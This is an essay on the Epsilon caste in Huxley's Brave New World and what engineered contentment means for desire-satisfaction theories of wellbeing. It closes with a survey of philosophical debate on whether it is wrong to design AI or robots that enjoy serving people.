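# Huxley's Epsilons: engineered contentment and the worth of satisfied preferences

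## How the novel makes its lower castes content, 1932 to 1958

The Epsilons are the lowest caste in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). They do the most menial work in a future society and enjoy it, because their government has bred, stunted and trained them from the egg onwards to want nothing else. Ethicists use them to test theories of wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The question is whether getting what you want makes you well off if someone else made you want it. Writers on artificial intelligence have since asked the same question about machines designed to enjoy serving people.

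The novel is set in the year 632 "After Ford", counted from the first Model T car. One World State governs two billion people through ten Controllers, under the motto "Community, Identity, Stability". Its citizens belong to five castes. Alphas and Betas do the managing and the skilled work, while the state produces the lower castes, Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons, in bulk for routine jobs. Each caste has its own colour (khaki for Deltas, black for Epsilons) and is divided into finer grades, such as Alpha-Plus and Epsilon-Minus. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, tells a group of students the history. The early government tried to force people to consume, but they refused en masse, and it machine-gunned eight hundred of them at Golders Green. The Controllers then decided that force was no good and turned to slower methods that removed people's desire to refuse.

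### From egg to worker

Citizens of the World State have no parents. They grow in bottles that travel on a conveyor through a dark cellar for 267 days, until staff "decant" them. Each Alpha or Beta comes from a separate egg. Lower-caste eggs leave the incubator after thirty-six hours for Bokanovsky's Process, which makes an egg divide by repeatedly interrupting its growth. Technicians give the eggs eight minutes of hard X-rays. A few die, and most of the others put out four buds. Technicians then chill the buds, which makes them divide again, and a nearly fatal dose of alcohol makes them divide once more. One egg produces between eight and ninety-six identical embryos, with seventy-two a good average. A second technique ripens about 150 eggs from a single ovary within two years, so one ovary yields nearly eleven thousand brothers and sisters of almost the same age.

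The Director of the London Hatchery, who is showing the students round, values the process because one egg can produce the whole staff of a small factory. Later in the book, a visitor tours such a factory, where 83 Deltas work the cold presses, 107 Epsilons work in the foundry, and another 63 Epsilons load the lorries. One egg cannot yield 107 people, so the foundry workers must come from at least two batches.

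Next, a mechanic slows the pump that sends blood substitute round the bottle, giving embryos less oxygen the lower their caste. The shortage damages the brain first and then the skeleton. Seventy per cent of the normal supply produces a dwarf, and anything less produces a useless, eyeless monster. Huxley names Epsilons when he describes this step, and the Director adds that Epsilons need an Epsilon heredity as well. The planners limit the stunting because they want workers with just enough intelligence for the job. A scientist in Mombasa has produced people who are full grown at six and a half, which would save years of upkeep, but they turned out too stupid even for Epsilon work.

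The embryos' bodies are also adapted to their future work. Future miners and steel workers for the tropics pass through hot tunnels and cool ones, and get painful X-rays in the cool ones, so they leave the bottle with a horror of cold. Chemical workers learn to tolerate lead and chlorine. Rocket engineers, who will do repairs in mid-air, are half starved while upright and get a double supply while upside down, until they are happy only when standing on their heads. Huxley does not give the caste of these batches, though he describes the Epsilons in the foundry as "heat-conditioned". The Director's maxim for all this conditioning is that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do". The result is an engineered preference, one that another agent has deliberately produced in someone, before or after birth.

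The novel gives less evidence about what happens to Epsilons after birth. Its best-known scene concerns Deltas, the caste that several later writers on robot ethics name. Nurses set eight-month-old Delta babies down in front of roses and picture books. When the babies reach for them, the head nurse sets off sirens and alarm bells, then sends an electric current through the floor. After two hundred repetitions the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state wants them to hate books because reading wastes the community's time and might undo some of their conditioning. Its reason for making them hate flowers is commercial. It once taught Gammas, Deltas and "even Epsilons" to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the countryside, but they bought nothing else there. It now teaches the masses to hate the country but love country sports, which need expensive equipment.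 Some of the lower castes' tastes are therefore meant to benefit the factories rather than to make the castes content.

The novel shows the sleep lessons, or hypnopaedia, in a dormitory of Beta children. A voice under each pillow murmurs that Alphas work too hard, that Gammas are stupid, that Epsilons are worse still and cannot read or write, and that the listener is so glad to be a Beta. The children hear this 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. Earlier experimenters had tried to teach facts this way and failed. One boy could recite a sentence saying that the Nile was the longest river in Africa, but could not answer when asked which river was the longest. It was easy to instill attitudes this way, and the Director thinks these should never rest on reasons.

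How much of this conditioning Epsilons receive is partly guesswork. If they cannot read, the shocks that teach children to hate books would serve no purpose for them. But the state does condition Epsilons after birth, since it once taught them to love nature, and Huxley mentions that all castes learn in their sleep to favour tall people.

The last method is soma, a drug that produces euphoria without a hangover. At a factory in Brentford, seven or eight hundred Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons queue after their shift for four half-gramme tablets each, or six on Saturdays. The upper castes take soma too. The need for a daily ration suggests that conditioning alone does not quite keep people content, and Mond more or less admits this when he calls soma the remedy if anything should go wrong.

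### Whether the lower castes mind

Lenina Crowne and Henry Foster, upper-caste colleagues at the Hatchery, are flying home from golf by helicopter when Lenina supposes that "Epsilons don't really mind being Epsilons". Henry answers that of course they don't, because they don't know what it is like to be anything else. Lenina says she is glad not to be one. Henry replies that if she were an Epsilon, her conditioning would have made her "no less thankful" not to be a Beta or an Alpha.

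Henry gives two different reasons why Epsilons are content. The first is ignorance, which would explain why an Epsilon does not complain but not why he would be positively pleased, as conditioning would make him. Henry and Lenina are poor witnesses because neither is an Epsilon, and a minute later they agree that everybody is happy now, a sentence each of them has heard 150 times a night for twelve years. Henry also does not notice that if conditioning makes an Epsilon's gladness suspect, it makes Lenina's suspect too.

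The liftman at the Hatchery is a small, ape-like Epsilon-Minus who spends his day in a dim shaft in what Huxley calls a "habitual stupor". When the lift reaches the top, he flings open the gates, blinks in the afternoon sun, and repeats the word "roof" in a voice of rapture. He smiles up at his passengers like a hopeful dog, but they walk off talking among themselves. He says the word once more, as a question, and then a loudspeaker orders him down to floor eighteen.

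The scene is very short, so it is limited evidence. Nothing in it shows that the liftman resents the shaft or has ever thought of staying on the roof. But he plainly has a capacity for delight that his job satisfies for only a few seconds at a time, and a man in a stupor is not obviously contented. Both points make Henry's confidence look less secure.

In the other relevant scene, a group of Deltas riots. John, whom the Londoners call the Savage, grew up outside the World State on a reservation in New Mexico. His mother has just died in a London hospital, and on his way out he walks into 162 Delta staff waiting for their soma. He tells them it is poison and asks whether they like being slaves, but they only stare at him with dull resentment. When he starts throwing the pillboxes out of the window to make them free, they attack him. Police spray the crowd with soma vapour and play a recorded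 plea for everyone to be good. Within two minutes the Deltas are hugging and kissing each other, and they then receive a fresh soma ration.

The riot can be read as proof that the Deltas really do want the life they have, since they will fight for a part of it, or as a sign of how shallow the peace is. Before John intervened, the official handing out the tablets had already quieted some shoving by threatening to stop, and workers who obey for fear of losing their drug seem less like people who love their work.

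### Mond's defence

After the riot John asks Mond why the state, which can get whatever it likes out of the bottles, doesn't make everybody a top-grade Alpha. Mond answers that he has no wish to have his throat cut, since an Alpha who had to do Epsilon work would go mad or start smashing things. The Controllers tried an all-Alpha society in the year 473, when they cleared Cyprus, settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, and left them to run the island. The settlers neglected the land and went on strike, and whoever had a low-grade job schemed to get a better one. Within six years there was civil war. When nineteen thousand were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that the best population is shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the water line, and says that the people below are happier than the people above. They do seven and a half hours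 of light work, then have soma, games, sex and the "feelies", which are films that the audience can also feel.

The Cyprus experiment shows at most that Alphas make bad Epsilons, not that anybody has to be an Epsilon, as Mond goes on to concede. The state could easily cut lower-caste hours to three or four a day, and its Inventions Office holds thousands of plans for saving labour. Mond leaves them unused because another trial, which put all of Ireland on a four-hour day, led to unrest and more soma use. Presumably the state had already raised those people to be helpless with free time. Both trials are also fictional, so Huxley chose their results.

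Mond says that only an Epsilon can be expected to make "Epsilon sacrifices", because to him they are not sacrifices but the line of least resistance. His conditioning, in Mond's image, has laid down the rails he runs along. Mond adds that conditioning keeps everyone inside a bottle, and that an Alpha's is merely roomier. He is right that the Epsilon gives up nothing he would rather have, but he does not address whether the Epsilon goes without anything that would have been good for him.

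### Huxley on the love of servitude

In a foreword he added in 1946, Huxley treated the caste system as a forecast. He wrote that government by clubs and firing squads was inefficient, and that a really efficient dictatorship would rule slaves who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". He expected governments to fund huge research projects on how to make people love their servitude, and to call this "the problem of happiness". They would first need to provide economic security, then develop better techniques of suggestion, a science of human differences to match people with posts, a harmless replacement for alcohol, and in the long run a system of eugenics to standardize the human product. He thought bottled babies were still far off, but the rest might be three or four generations away.

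Huxley also regretted having offered John only the World State or the reservation. If he rewrote the book, he would add a third community, where people ranked the greatest happiness below what he called man's "Final End", a direct knowledge of the divine. So he disagreed with Mond about putting happiness first, not about whether the lower castes were happy.

In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), a book of essays on threats to freedom, Huxley ruled out genetic standardization as a practical possibility. He now saw the danger in what rulers could do to people after birth, by reward and manipulation, and he thought that under a scientific dictator most people would "grow up to love their servitude". He called the manipulated person's servitude "strictly objective", because the person believes himself free and only others can see that he is not. This account fits a citizen captured by propaganda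 better than it fits an Epsilon, because the citizen had other possibilities before someone closed them off, while an Epsilon's were already being closed off when he was an embryo in a bottle.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well so far as it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On their view, an Epsilon does well if Mond is right about how life feels below the water line, though the liftman gives some reason for doubt. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, typically knowledge, achievement, friendship and some control over their own lives. An Epsilon has almost no knowledge and no say in anything, so he fares badly on most such lists however cheerful he is.

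Desire theory equates wellbeing with preference satisfaction. A preference is satisfied when the world is as someone wants it to be, whatever that person feels. A father who wants his daughter to be safe abroad has what he wants if she is safe, even if no news reaches him. Mond says of his citizens that "they never want what they can't get". If wellbeing depends on having no unmet desires, then by this account they are about as well off as people can be, Epsilons included. If it depends on the number and strength of fulfilled desires, an Epsilon with few and simple wants is less well off, but still nothing in his life goes against his wishes. Many philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

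## The case against equating wellbeing with satisfied preferences

The objection to desire theory has five steps.

1. An Epsilon has what he wants.
2. If wellbeing consists in preference satisfaction, anyone who has what he wants is well off.
3. So if desire theory is true, an Epsilon is well off.
4. An Epsilon is not well off.
5. So desire theory is false.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so anyone who wants to keep desire theory has to reject step 1, 2 or 4.

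Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, reduced a whole family of objections to this pattern: some desires do their owner no good when satisfied, desire theory leaves no room for such desires, so the theory is false. Heathwood defends the theory, and also stated its simplest version exactly. It counts only what a person wants for its own sake, and only while the person still wants it. The amount of wellbeing in a life is then:

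total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

On this formula, step 2 is too hasty, because an Epsilon's few and simple wants earn him only a low score. But this reply depends on which wants the Hatchery happens to give him. Its technicians can condition a man to be happy only when he is standing on his head, so they could presumably condition a liftman to long passionately, several hundred times a day, to open the gates. He would then score higher than a busy Alpha with some disappointments, but most people's doubts about his life would remain.

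The liftman's stupor and the daily soma ration also give some reason to doubt step 1. The objection is strongest if the conditioning works as well as the Controllers intend, so we will assume from here on that it does.

### From sour grapes to the supplied addict

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful thought about all the relevant facts. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for this man if nothing could change him. By 1982 Rawls was attacking a related idea, that a single public scale of satisfaction could rank everybody's life. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, he objected that people who accepted such a scale would be "bare persons", ready to drop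 any conviction or loyalty for a life that scored higher. An Alpha with a broken heart who accepted the scale should therefore welcome an operation that turned him into a cheerful Epsilon.

Jon Elster's essay on sour grapes (1982) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one fitted to the limited options open to him. If wellbeing is preference satisfaction, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm. Elster asked why satisfied wants should determine what is just when a lack of options had shaped those wants.

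Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum found the same thing in real poverty. Sen wrote in 1987 that the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife learn to take pleasure in small mercies in order to survive. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and did not think their conditions unhealthy until a government programme gave them a basis for comparison. Both concluded that public policy should look at what people are able to do and be, not only at whether they complain.

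These cases are easier for the critic than the Epsilon's. The women in Andhra Pradesh began to ask for more once they knew more was possible, so their later wants are evidence that something had been missing. The fox presumably liked grapes before he failed to reach them. An Epsilon gave nothing up, and because the Hatchery damaged his brain before he had any wants, showing him a better life might leave him unmoved.

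Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is closer to Huxley's case, because in it someone else manufactures the desire. Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire would become very painful if it went unmet for an hour, but he will give you all the doses you need. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, whereas soma feels good. If wellbeing is the total of your satisfied desires, Parfit has greatly improved your life, because each morning adds another strong one. He thought this conclusion plainly wrong.

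### Who names the novel

None of these examples comes from Huxley. Writers who cite *Brave New World* are mostly arguing about biotechnology, and they care more about dignity than wellbeing. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who opposes the technical remaking of human nature, cites the novel in warning that "Promethean man will become a contented cow", which describes the whole society rather than a particular caste. Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), lists Alphas, Betas, Epsilons and Gammas as groups bred so far apart that there is no longer one human race.

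*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers Kass from the position of a philosopher who favours human enhancement. Nick Bostrom calls Huxley's society "caste-bound" but doesn't name a caste. He points out that its citizens have abilities well below ours, and that their rulers have also conditioned them not to want the abilities they lack. He therefore reads the novel as a depiction of deliberate crippling, the opposite of enhancement. This description fits the Epsilons better than anyone else in the novel. But when Bostrom says these people would score low on dignity, he means excellence or worthiness, and a person can have little of that and still have a life that is good for him.

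### Counting only some desires

Most defenders of desire theory respond by counting only certain kinds of desires, hoping that this will exclude an Epsilon's.

The usual proposal is to count informed desires. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on this view, what is good for you is what you would want if you knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, apart from facts about value. This works for someone who wants cherry pie and doesn't know he has become allergic to cherries. It is much harder to apply to an Epsilon, who lacks the mental capacity to understand the facts. He could sit through a lecture on astronomy and still want only to operate his lift. If the theorist imagines repairing his brain as well, the resulting desires belong to a very different mind, and satisfying them may do nothing for the actual Epsilon. James Griffin made this point about himself,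 saying that he might love caviar if he were better educated, but that giving it to him as he is would not benefit him.

Some theorists therefore ask what your informed self would want for you as you are. Heathwood replies that your informed self might despise you. Stipulating that it wants what is good for you makes the definition circular. And even a kindly informed self might recommend the lift, the soma and longer stops at the roof, since an Epsilon can enjoy them. Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of this literature, because theorists bring them in to solve whatever problem comes up.

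Information can also fail to help people whose brains are undamaged. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, discusses Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and has told her for years that she is stupid and ugly. Celie desperately wants the beatings to stop, but she doesn't see how much better her life could be, because she thinks someone like her can't expect much. Her sense of what matters and what she deserves also needs correcting, and a list of facts may not change it. The World State's sleep lessons instil this sort of attitude, so supplying missing facts would undo little of their effect.

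Another proposal appeals to second-order desires and counts only the desires that a person wants to have. This excludes the craving of an addict who hates it. But the state trains its citizens to be glad of their caste as well as to like their work, so a well-conditioned Epsilon would endorse his desires, and they would count. If he is too dull to have any view about them, the theory implies that nothing he gets does him any good, and Heathwood objects that the same would be true of animals and people who live in the moment. Parfit's own remedy was to count only desires about one's whole life or large parts of it, which would exclude the desire for the morning injections. But an Epsilon either has no such desires or has the one his conditioning gave him.

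### Whether it matters where a desire came from

One proposal that seems to suit the Epsilon is to count only autonomous desires. Its best-known form comes from Wayne Sumner, who is not a desire theorist. He holds that wellbeing is happiness with one's life, provided that the happiness is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) quotes a 1996 passage in which Sumner takes up Sen's examples of the beggar and the housewife and says that such people "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". A desire theorist could borrow the autonomy requirement and apply it to Epsilons, where it would exclude nearly everything they want.

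Sumner does not apply the requirement to animals and small children, however. As Petersen explains, a creature that cannot be autonomous needs only to enjoy its life. An Epsilon's contentment therefore does not count if the Hatchery stunts him only a little, because he could have formed his own values, but it counts in full if the Hatchery stunts him so badly that he never could have. The odd result is that the state could improve its workers' wellbeing, as Sumner defines it, by cutting their oxygen further.

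Heathwood rejects the requirement. Suppose that late-night advertising makes a sleepless man want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. Often he will stop wanting it by the time it arrives, and then he gets no benefit. But if he is delighted with it and stays delighted, Heathwood says that he is better off, and that an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective. In "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), Dale Dorsey similarly argued that a preference does not lose its importance merely because someone adapted it to their circumstances, and that when such a preference does lack importance, the reason is something else about it. This seems right about ordinary cases. Most children who want to be astronauts grow out of it, partly because they won't be chosen, and nobody thinks that this spoils their later careers. If Dorsey is right, pointing out that the Epsilon's wants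 fit his situation does not establish step 4, and the critic has to say what else is wrong with them.

Heathwood's later answer, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), concerns the desire itself rather than its history. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely appealing, and counts only the second as relevant to wellbeing. Warren Quinn had imagined a man whose strange state makes him turn on every radio he sees, without caring whether it plays. Turning on radios does this man no good, and Heathwood says the same of Parfit's addict and the drug. But if the addict does look forward to the drug and it has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks giving it to him is like introducing him to a new food or hobby.

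On this view, the liftman benefits from his rapture at the roof but not from opening the gates in a stupor. The theory therefore explains what is wrong with drugging a worker into a stupor, but not what is wrong with making an Epsilon eager to work. The Director's maxim about liking what you've got to do suggests that the Hatchery aims to produce eager Epsilons. If it succeeds, Heathwood's position implies that they are well off to that extent.

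### Accepting that he is well off

The remaining option is to deny step 4. The main reason to deny it is also what makes desire theory attractive. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that nothing can be good for a person if it has no connection with what they would find at all attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Giving a library to one of the book-hating Deltas would do him little good. An objective-list theorist might answer that the books are no use to him now, but that he would have had a better life if he could have loved them.

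Someone who denies step 4 can still condemn the World State for damaging embryos, for injustice, or for treating people as equipment. They can say that readers confuse their horror at these things with a judgement about how the Epsilon's life goes for him. But the damage looks like something bad for the Epsilon himself. Thomas Nagel, in "Death" (1970), described an intelligent adult reduced by a brain injury to the condition of a contented infant, and argued that this is a severe misfortune for the man although he doesn't mind. A desire theorist can explain this by pointing to the plans the man had and the satisfactions he will miss. An Epsilon had no plans before he was damaged, so the theorist can point only to missed satisfactions, and the Hatchery can always give him more of the kind he likes.

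### The desire machine

The short philosophical paper *The Desire Machine* describes minor brain surgery that makes you want everything that actually happens. After the surgery, you live in the real world and are never frustrated again. You also do very little, since you have no reason to change a world you wholly approve of. Desire theory seems to imply that you should have the operation, and the paper treats this as a refutation of the theory in its pure form.

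Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a problem for hedonism because it simulates whatever you want, giving you the pleasure while your desires about the real world go unmet. The desire machine changes you rather than the world so that your desires really are satisfied, which is also a problem for desire theory.

The argument depends on how to judge a change of desire. If you judge it by the desires you have beforehand, almost every change looks like a mistake, and adults should have kept wanting what they wanted at five. Judging it by the desires you will have afterwards makes easily satisfied desires look best. Wanting to take up woodworking would then be better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting what is already the case would be better still.

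A defender might say that desires should change only in small steps that cohere with the ones you already have, which would rule out the surgery. *The Desire Machine* replies that coherence is too easy to achieve, since Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia cohered with his other wishes. It adds that the rule shows at best that you should not enter the machine, while a life spent entirely under its influence would still count as the better one. The Epsilon is in that position, since he has never lived outside his conditioning and his few desires cohere very well.

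*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* suggests a different repair, which is to value satisfying the preferences people already have, but not creating new ones in order to satisfy them. Under this rule, the Hatchery adds no value by producing a want together with the means of meeting it. But the rule also gives no reason to say that the Epsilon is badly off, because he had no earlier preferences to override.

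The remedy in *The Desire Machine* is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and the paper argues that desire is fitting when its object is desirable. Wellbeing then becomes a weighted sum:

wellbeing = sum of (each satisfied desire × how fitting it is)

Someone who leaves the machine wanting every injustice in the world has many satisfied desires, but they carry very little weight. Weighting desires by how fitting they are gives up pure subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes alone settle what is good for them, because the weights do not depend on what anyone actually wants. The paper presents this as a partial departure, since what is fitting can vary with who has the desire. For example, it is fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food.

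That concession creates a problem in the Epsilon's case. If dog food suits a dog because of the kind of creature it is, lift work might suit an Epsilon because of the kind of creature the Hatchery has made. To avoid this conclusion, the theorist must judge him by what human beings in general could be, which is close to what objective-list theorists do. A sum also allows quantity to make up for quality. If friendship had a weight of 0.9 and opening a lift gate 0.1, opening nine gates would count as much as one friendship, and the liftman opens far more than nine.

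### Removing one wrong at a time

The World State does at least four things to an Epsilon: it stunts his capacities, implants his desires, puts him beneath other people for their benefit, and leaves him no way out. Readers encounter these together, so it is hard to know which of them makes step 4 seem true. It helps to remove them one at a time.

Suppose the embryo gets a normal supply of oxygen, and the conditioning is so effective that he grows up to love the lift anyway. He is then like Rawls's grass-counter, except that his preference was engineered. The objection still applies, because he has abilities he will never use. But the appeal to informed desires can now be applied to him, because he can understand what other lives are like. If he does and still prefers the lift, a desire theorist can say with more confidence that it is good for him.

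An Epsilon who was stunted by a deliberate oxygen shortage but never conditioned might drift into lift work because it suits him. The complaint that somebody damaged his brain would be just as strong. To see how much of that complaint concerns his wellbeing, we can compare him with a man whose oxygen shortage was an accident of birth. Many people would hesitate to say that a man with a severe intellectual disability who likes his job cannot be well off, and they would be right to hesitate. If he can be well off, so can an Epsilon who leads exactly the same life, unless the history of a life can make it worse for the person living it. A critic could instead say that the damage is a misfortune in both cases. That is still an objection to desire theory, but it has nothing to do with engineered preferences.

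Subordination seems to matter less to step 4. If the same man, with the same tastes, lived in a society without castes, where his neighbours treated him as an equal and nobody profited from his hours in the shaft, there would be no exploitation and much less injustice. His life would still be very narrow, so anyone who thought it a poor one for that reason should still think so. Equal treatment may bring him friends, though, which would be a real improvement under most theories.

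The last change is to give the Epsilon a way out. Letting him leave achieves little if the conditioning works, because he won't want to. Hawkins notes that Celie always had the power to leave her husband, and she stayed for years. A real way out would have to let the Epsilon see why anyone might take it. That would require a treatment that restored his mind and loosened his conditioning, with the option of going back. No Epsilon in the novel is offered this, but if one tried it for a year and then asked to go back to operating his lift, it would be hard to insist that he was wrong about his own good.

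## Beings designed to enjoy serving, 2007 to 2026

Robots raise the Epsilon's problem in a simpler form, because a designer could make a robot love housework without damaging a brain or frightening a baby. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Steve Petersen (2007), not the Petersen who discussed Sumner, argued that we may build creatures about as intelligent as ourselves who want to do the jobs we dislike. Everyone he had found writing on the question called this a new form of slavery. Several philosophers have since tried to explain what is wrong with his answer. They are all discussing AI systems with moral status, meaning systems that matter for their own sake, as people and many animals do. Philosophers disagree about whether any present system has moral status.

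### The laundry robot

Petersen defines slavery as forcing someone to work against their will, and he does not defend it. He imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm, and that would come to your house hoping to do some washing. He compares it to a retriever, which breeders have shaped to love fetching. If we made the dog much cleverer without changing its desires, it would fetch more resourcefully, and we would still not wrong it by letting it fetch. He thinks a passion for laundry is no more arbitrary than our taste for tea.

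His case depends on a distinction between altering a person and creating one. He says it is plainly wrong to replace an existing person's desires with servile ones that the person would have rejected. But the robot has wanted to do laundry for as long as it has existed, so nobody has overridden any earlier desires.

The main objection he considers is that if we may design eager robot servants, we may also design eager human ones, of which he considers Huxley's Deltas a fair example. He shares the revulsion at designing such people but finds it hard to justify, so he searches three ethical traditions for a reason against it that also applies to robots.

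A Kantian would ask whether the servant is autonomous. If it is, it has made clean laundry its own goal, and we respect it by letting it do the washing. We also benefit, but customers benefit from a shopkeeper without treating him as a mere means, as long as they respect his ends. If the servant is not autonomous, Petersen says, we can no more wrong it than we can wrong a washing machine. This overlooks that a creature without autonomy might still suffer, though one that enjoys laundry does not suffer from doing it.

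On an Aristotelian view, humans flourish by living as suits their kind, so a designer who steers a human away from that life deprives him of his own good. This would explain what is wrong with making a Delta. But a robot has no natural function, only the one its designers chose, so the laundry robot flourishes by doing laundry. Anyone who judges an Epsilon by what humans in general could be will also have trouble extending that judgement to a machine.

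John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and Petersen considers this the central issue. The laundry robot seems to miss out on friendship, art and philosophy, although a robot nanny or a robot that proves theorems for us might have a very fulfilling life. The objection to the laundry robot is that we have substituted a worse life for a better one, but Petersen replies that nobody has lost the better life.

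### The laundry Delta and the philosopher Alpha

Suppose the planners can make either a Delta who loves laundry or an Alpha who loves philosophy. Petersen assumes that desires built in from the start are part of who someone is, so these are two possible people rather than two possible lives for one person. If the planners choose the Alpha, the Delta never exists, and somebody else gets the better life. A Delta who is glad to be alive therefore cannot complain that the planners left him worse off than he would have been.

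In the non-identity problem, an act can seem wrong because of the life it gives someone, even though that person has a life worth living and would not have existed without the act. The most famous discussion is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Petersen illustrates the problem in *Designing People to Serve* (2011) with the miller's daughter who promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would never have married the king, and that child would never have been born. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not exist, the promise harmed nobody, but it is hard to accept that as a defence of the promise.

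One answer is that creating the worse of two possible lives can be wrong even though it harms no one in particular. Petersen finds this plausible, and it implies that the planners should choose the Alpha if they can make only one person. But a factory that builds a laundry robot may be adding a happy life to the world without giving up a philosopher robot. Petersen argues that if it is wrong to add a life with only lower pleasures, then we ought to prevent the birth of animals.

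Petersen admits that his position has a problem. Agreeing that we may add such lives is the most controversial step towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit found no way of avoiding this conclusion that satisfied him, and Petersen doesn't offer one.

Huxley's castes fit this argument badly. On a common view, a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm but could have had a different upbringing. On that view, the embryo that the Hatchery starves of oxygen would otherwise have grown into the same man with a better brain. The babies who get shocks for reaching for roses already exist. In both cases the state alters someone, which Petersen condemns. The Deltas therefore have a complaint that a robot built from nothing lacks, and horror at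 the novel is weak evidence against building the robot. For a matching human case, Petersen imagines people grown from DNA that designers have written from scratch, with no earlier embryo to displace.

Petersen also sets conditions on creating robots that enjoy serving. Nobody may own them, though people might pay to have one created. A robot that reasons its way out of loving laundry must be free to stop, and if people no longer wore clothes, we would owe the robots that still love laundry some dirty clothes to wash. In 2007 he warned that people who stand to gain from robot labour would be too ready to believe arguments like his, and by 2011 he could not always shake a feeling that the conclusion was "ethically fishy".

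### The designers' attitude

In a 2019 reply, Bartek Chomanski grants that robot servants could be autonomous on some accounts of autonomy, and that they might do more good than harm. He argues that the wrong lies in the designers' attitude, a vice he calls manipulativeness, which is being too ready to steer other people's choices. They choose the servant's career and give it desires so strong that it will almost never pick another, although it can reason about how to live. This argument avoids the non-identity problem because an attitude can be a vice even if nobody ends up worse off.

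Petersen had dismissed the claim that designing servants is unvirtuous, since it came with no explanation. Chomanski supplies one. Petersen can still reply that there are no choices to steer before the robot exists, and that anyone who designs a mind has to give it some desires or leave them to chance. A designer who makes a robot hate cruelty also settles much of what it will later choose. Chomanski therefore needs to distinguish giving a mind a character from steering it too much. He thinks that designing a robot with an 80 per cent chance of choosing service would still be steering it too much, and he concedes that any exact threshold may be arbitrary.

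### Self-respect and the chance to change its mind

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) answer Petersen with the example of a talking cow, adapted from a comic novel by Douglas Adams. The cow introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is eager to be killed for their steaks. Its mind is like a human's, so its life matters as much as theirs, but it behaves as if its life mattered less than a good dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers for giving it too little self-respect. They propose that any AI with human-level moral status should properly appreciate its own value.

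Petersen had already called the cow probably impermissible in a footnote, so it does not settle the case of a robot that washes clothes and lives for decades. Robo-Jeeves, another of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples, is closer to that case. He is a robot butler who adopts every wish and opinion of his owner, Bertie Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must too. If a bomb shelter has room for one more, Wooster will get the place. Petersen can answer that laws could protect robots in emergencies, and that his robot wants clean laundry, not whatever its owner wants, and is free to think its owner foolish.

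Schwitzgebel and Garza would also require designers to give any AI that can reflect on its values a real opportunity, over time, to explore different ones. In their example, Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act on waking is to dive joyfully into the Sun to collect data, as its makers intended. Second Probe ends up with much the same mind and makes the same dive, but it had robot parents, went to school, met other ways of living and gradually settled on solar science. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own.

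Petersen agrees that a person must be able to reconsider their desires, but he doubts that a designed origin makes anyone less free. Natural selection might one day produce humans with a much stronger inborn love of mathematics, and nobody would call them less free than us. He argues that a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them, built by a machine, would be just as free. This challenges the idea that design itself destroys freedom, but it is weaker against Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection that Sun Probe never had time to test its values.

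Petersen could give his robot a childhood and still expect it to go on loving laundry, because he thinks giving up laundry would be about as hard for the robot as giving up food or sex is for us. It is unclear whether an opportunity is real if designers are confident that no one will take it, and the same doubt applies to offering an Epsilon a way out.

### Autonomy without coercion

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024), a working paper since accepted by the *Philosophical Quarterly*, opens with the Deltas and their flowers. Bales then imagines AI servants whose treatment lacks most of the other wrongs done to the Deltas. They are roughly as clever as people, happy in their work and free to leave, and they never do anything immoral. These willing servants are designed to want to serve, and to have no contrary desire, from the first moment of their existence. Bales argues that creating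 them would still impair their autonomy, by which he means being appropriately self-governing.

One of Bales's arguments starts from the AI servant's desires, which he calls derivative. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to drive because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares the servant to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill in 1973, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Unlike the AI, she presumably keeps some wishes of her own. Bales holds that self-government requires self-respect, and that someone whose reasons all come from another person's wishes is not responding properly to their own worth.

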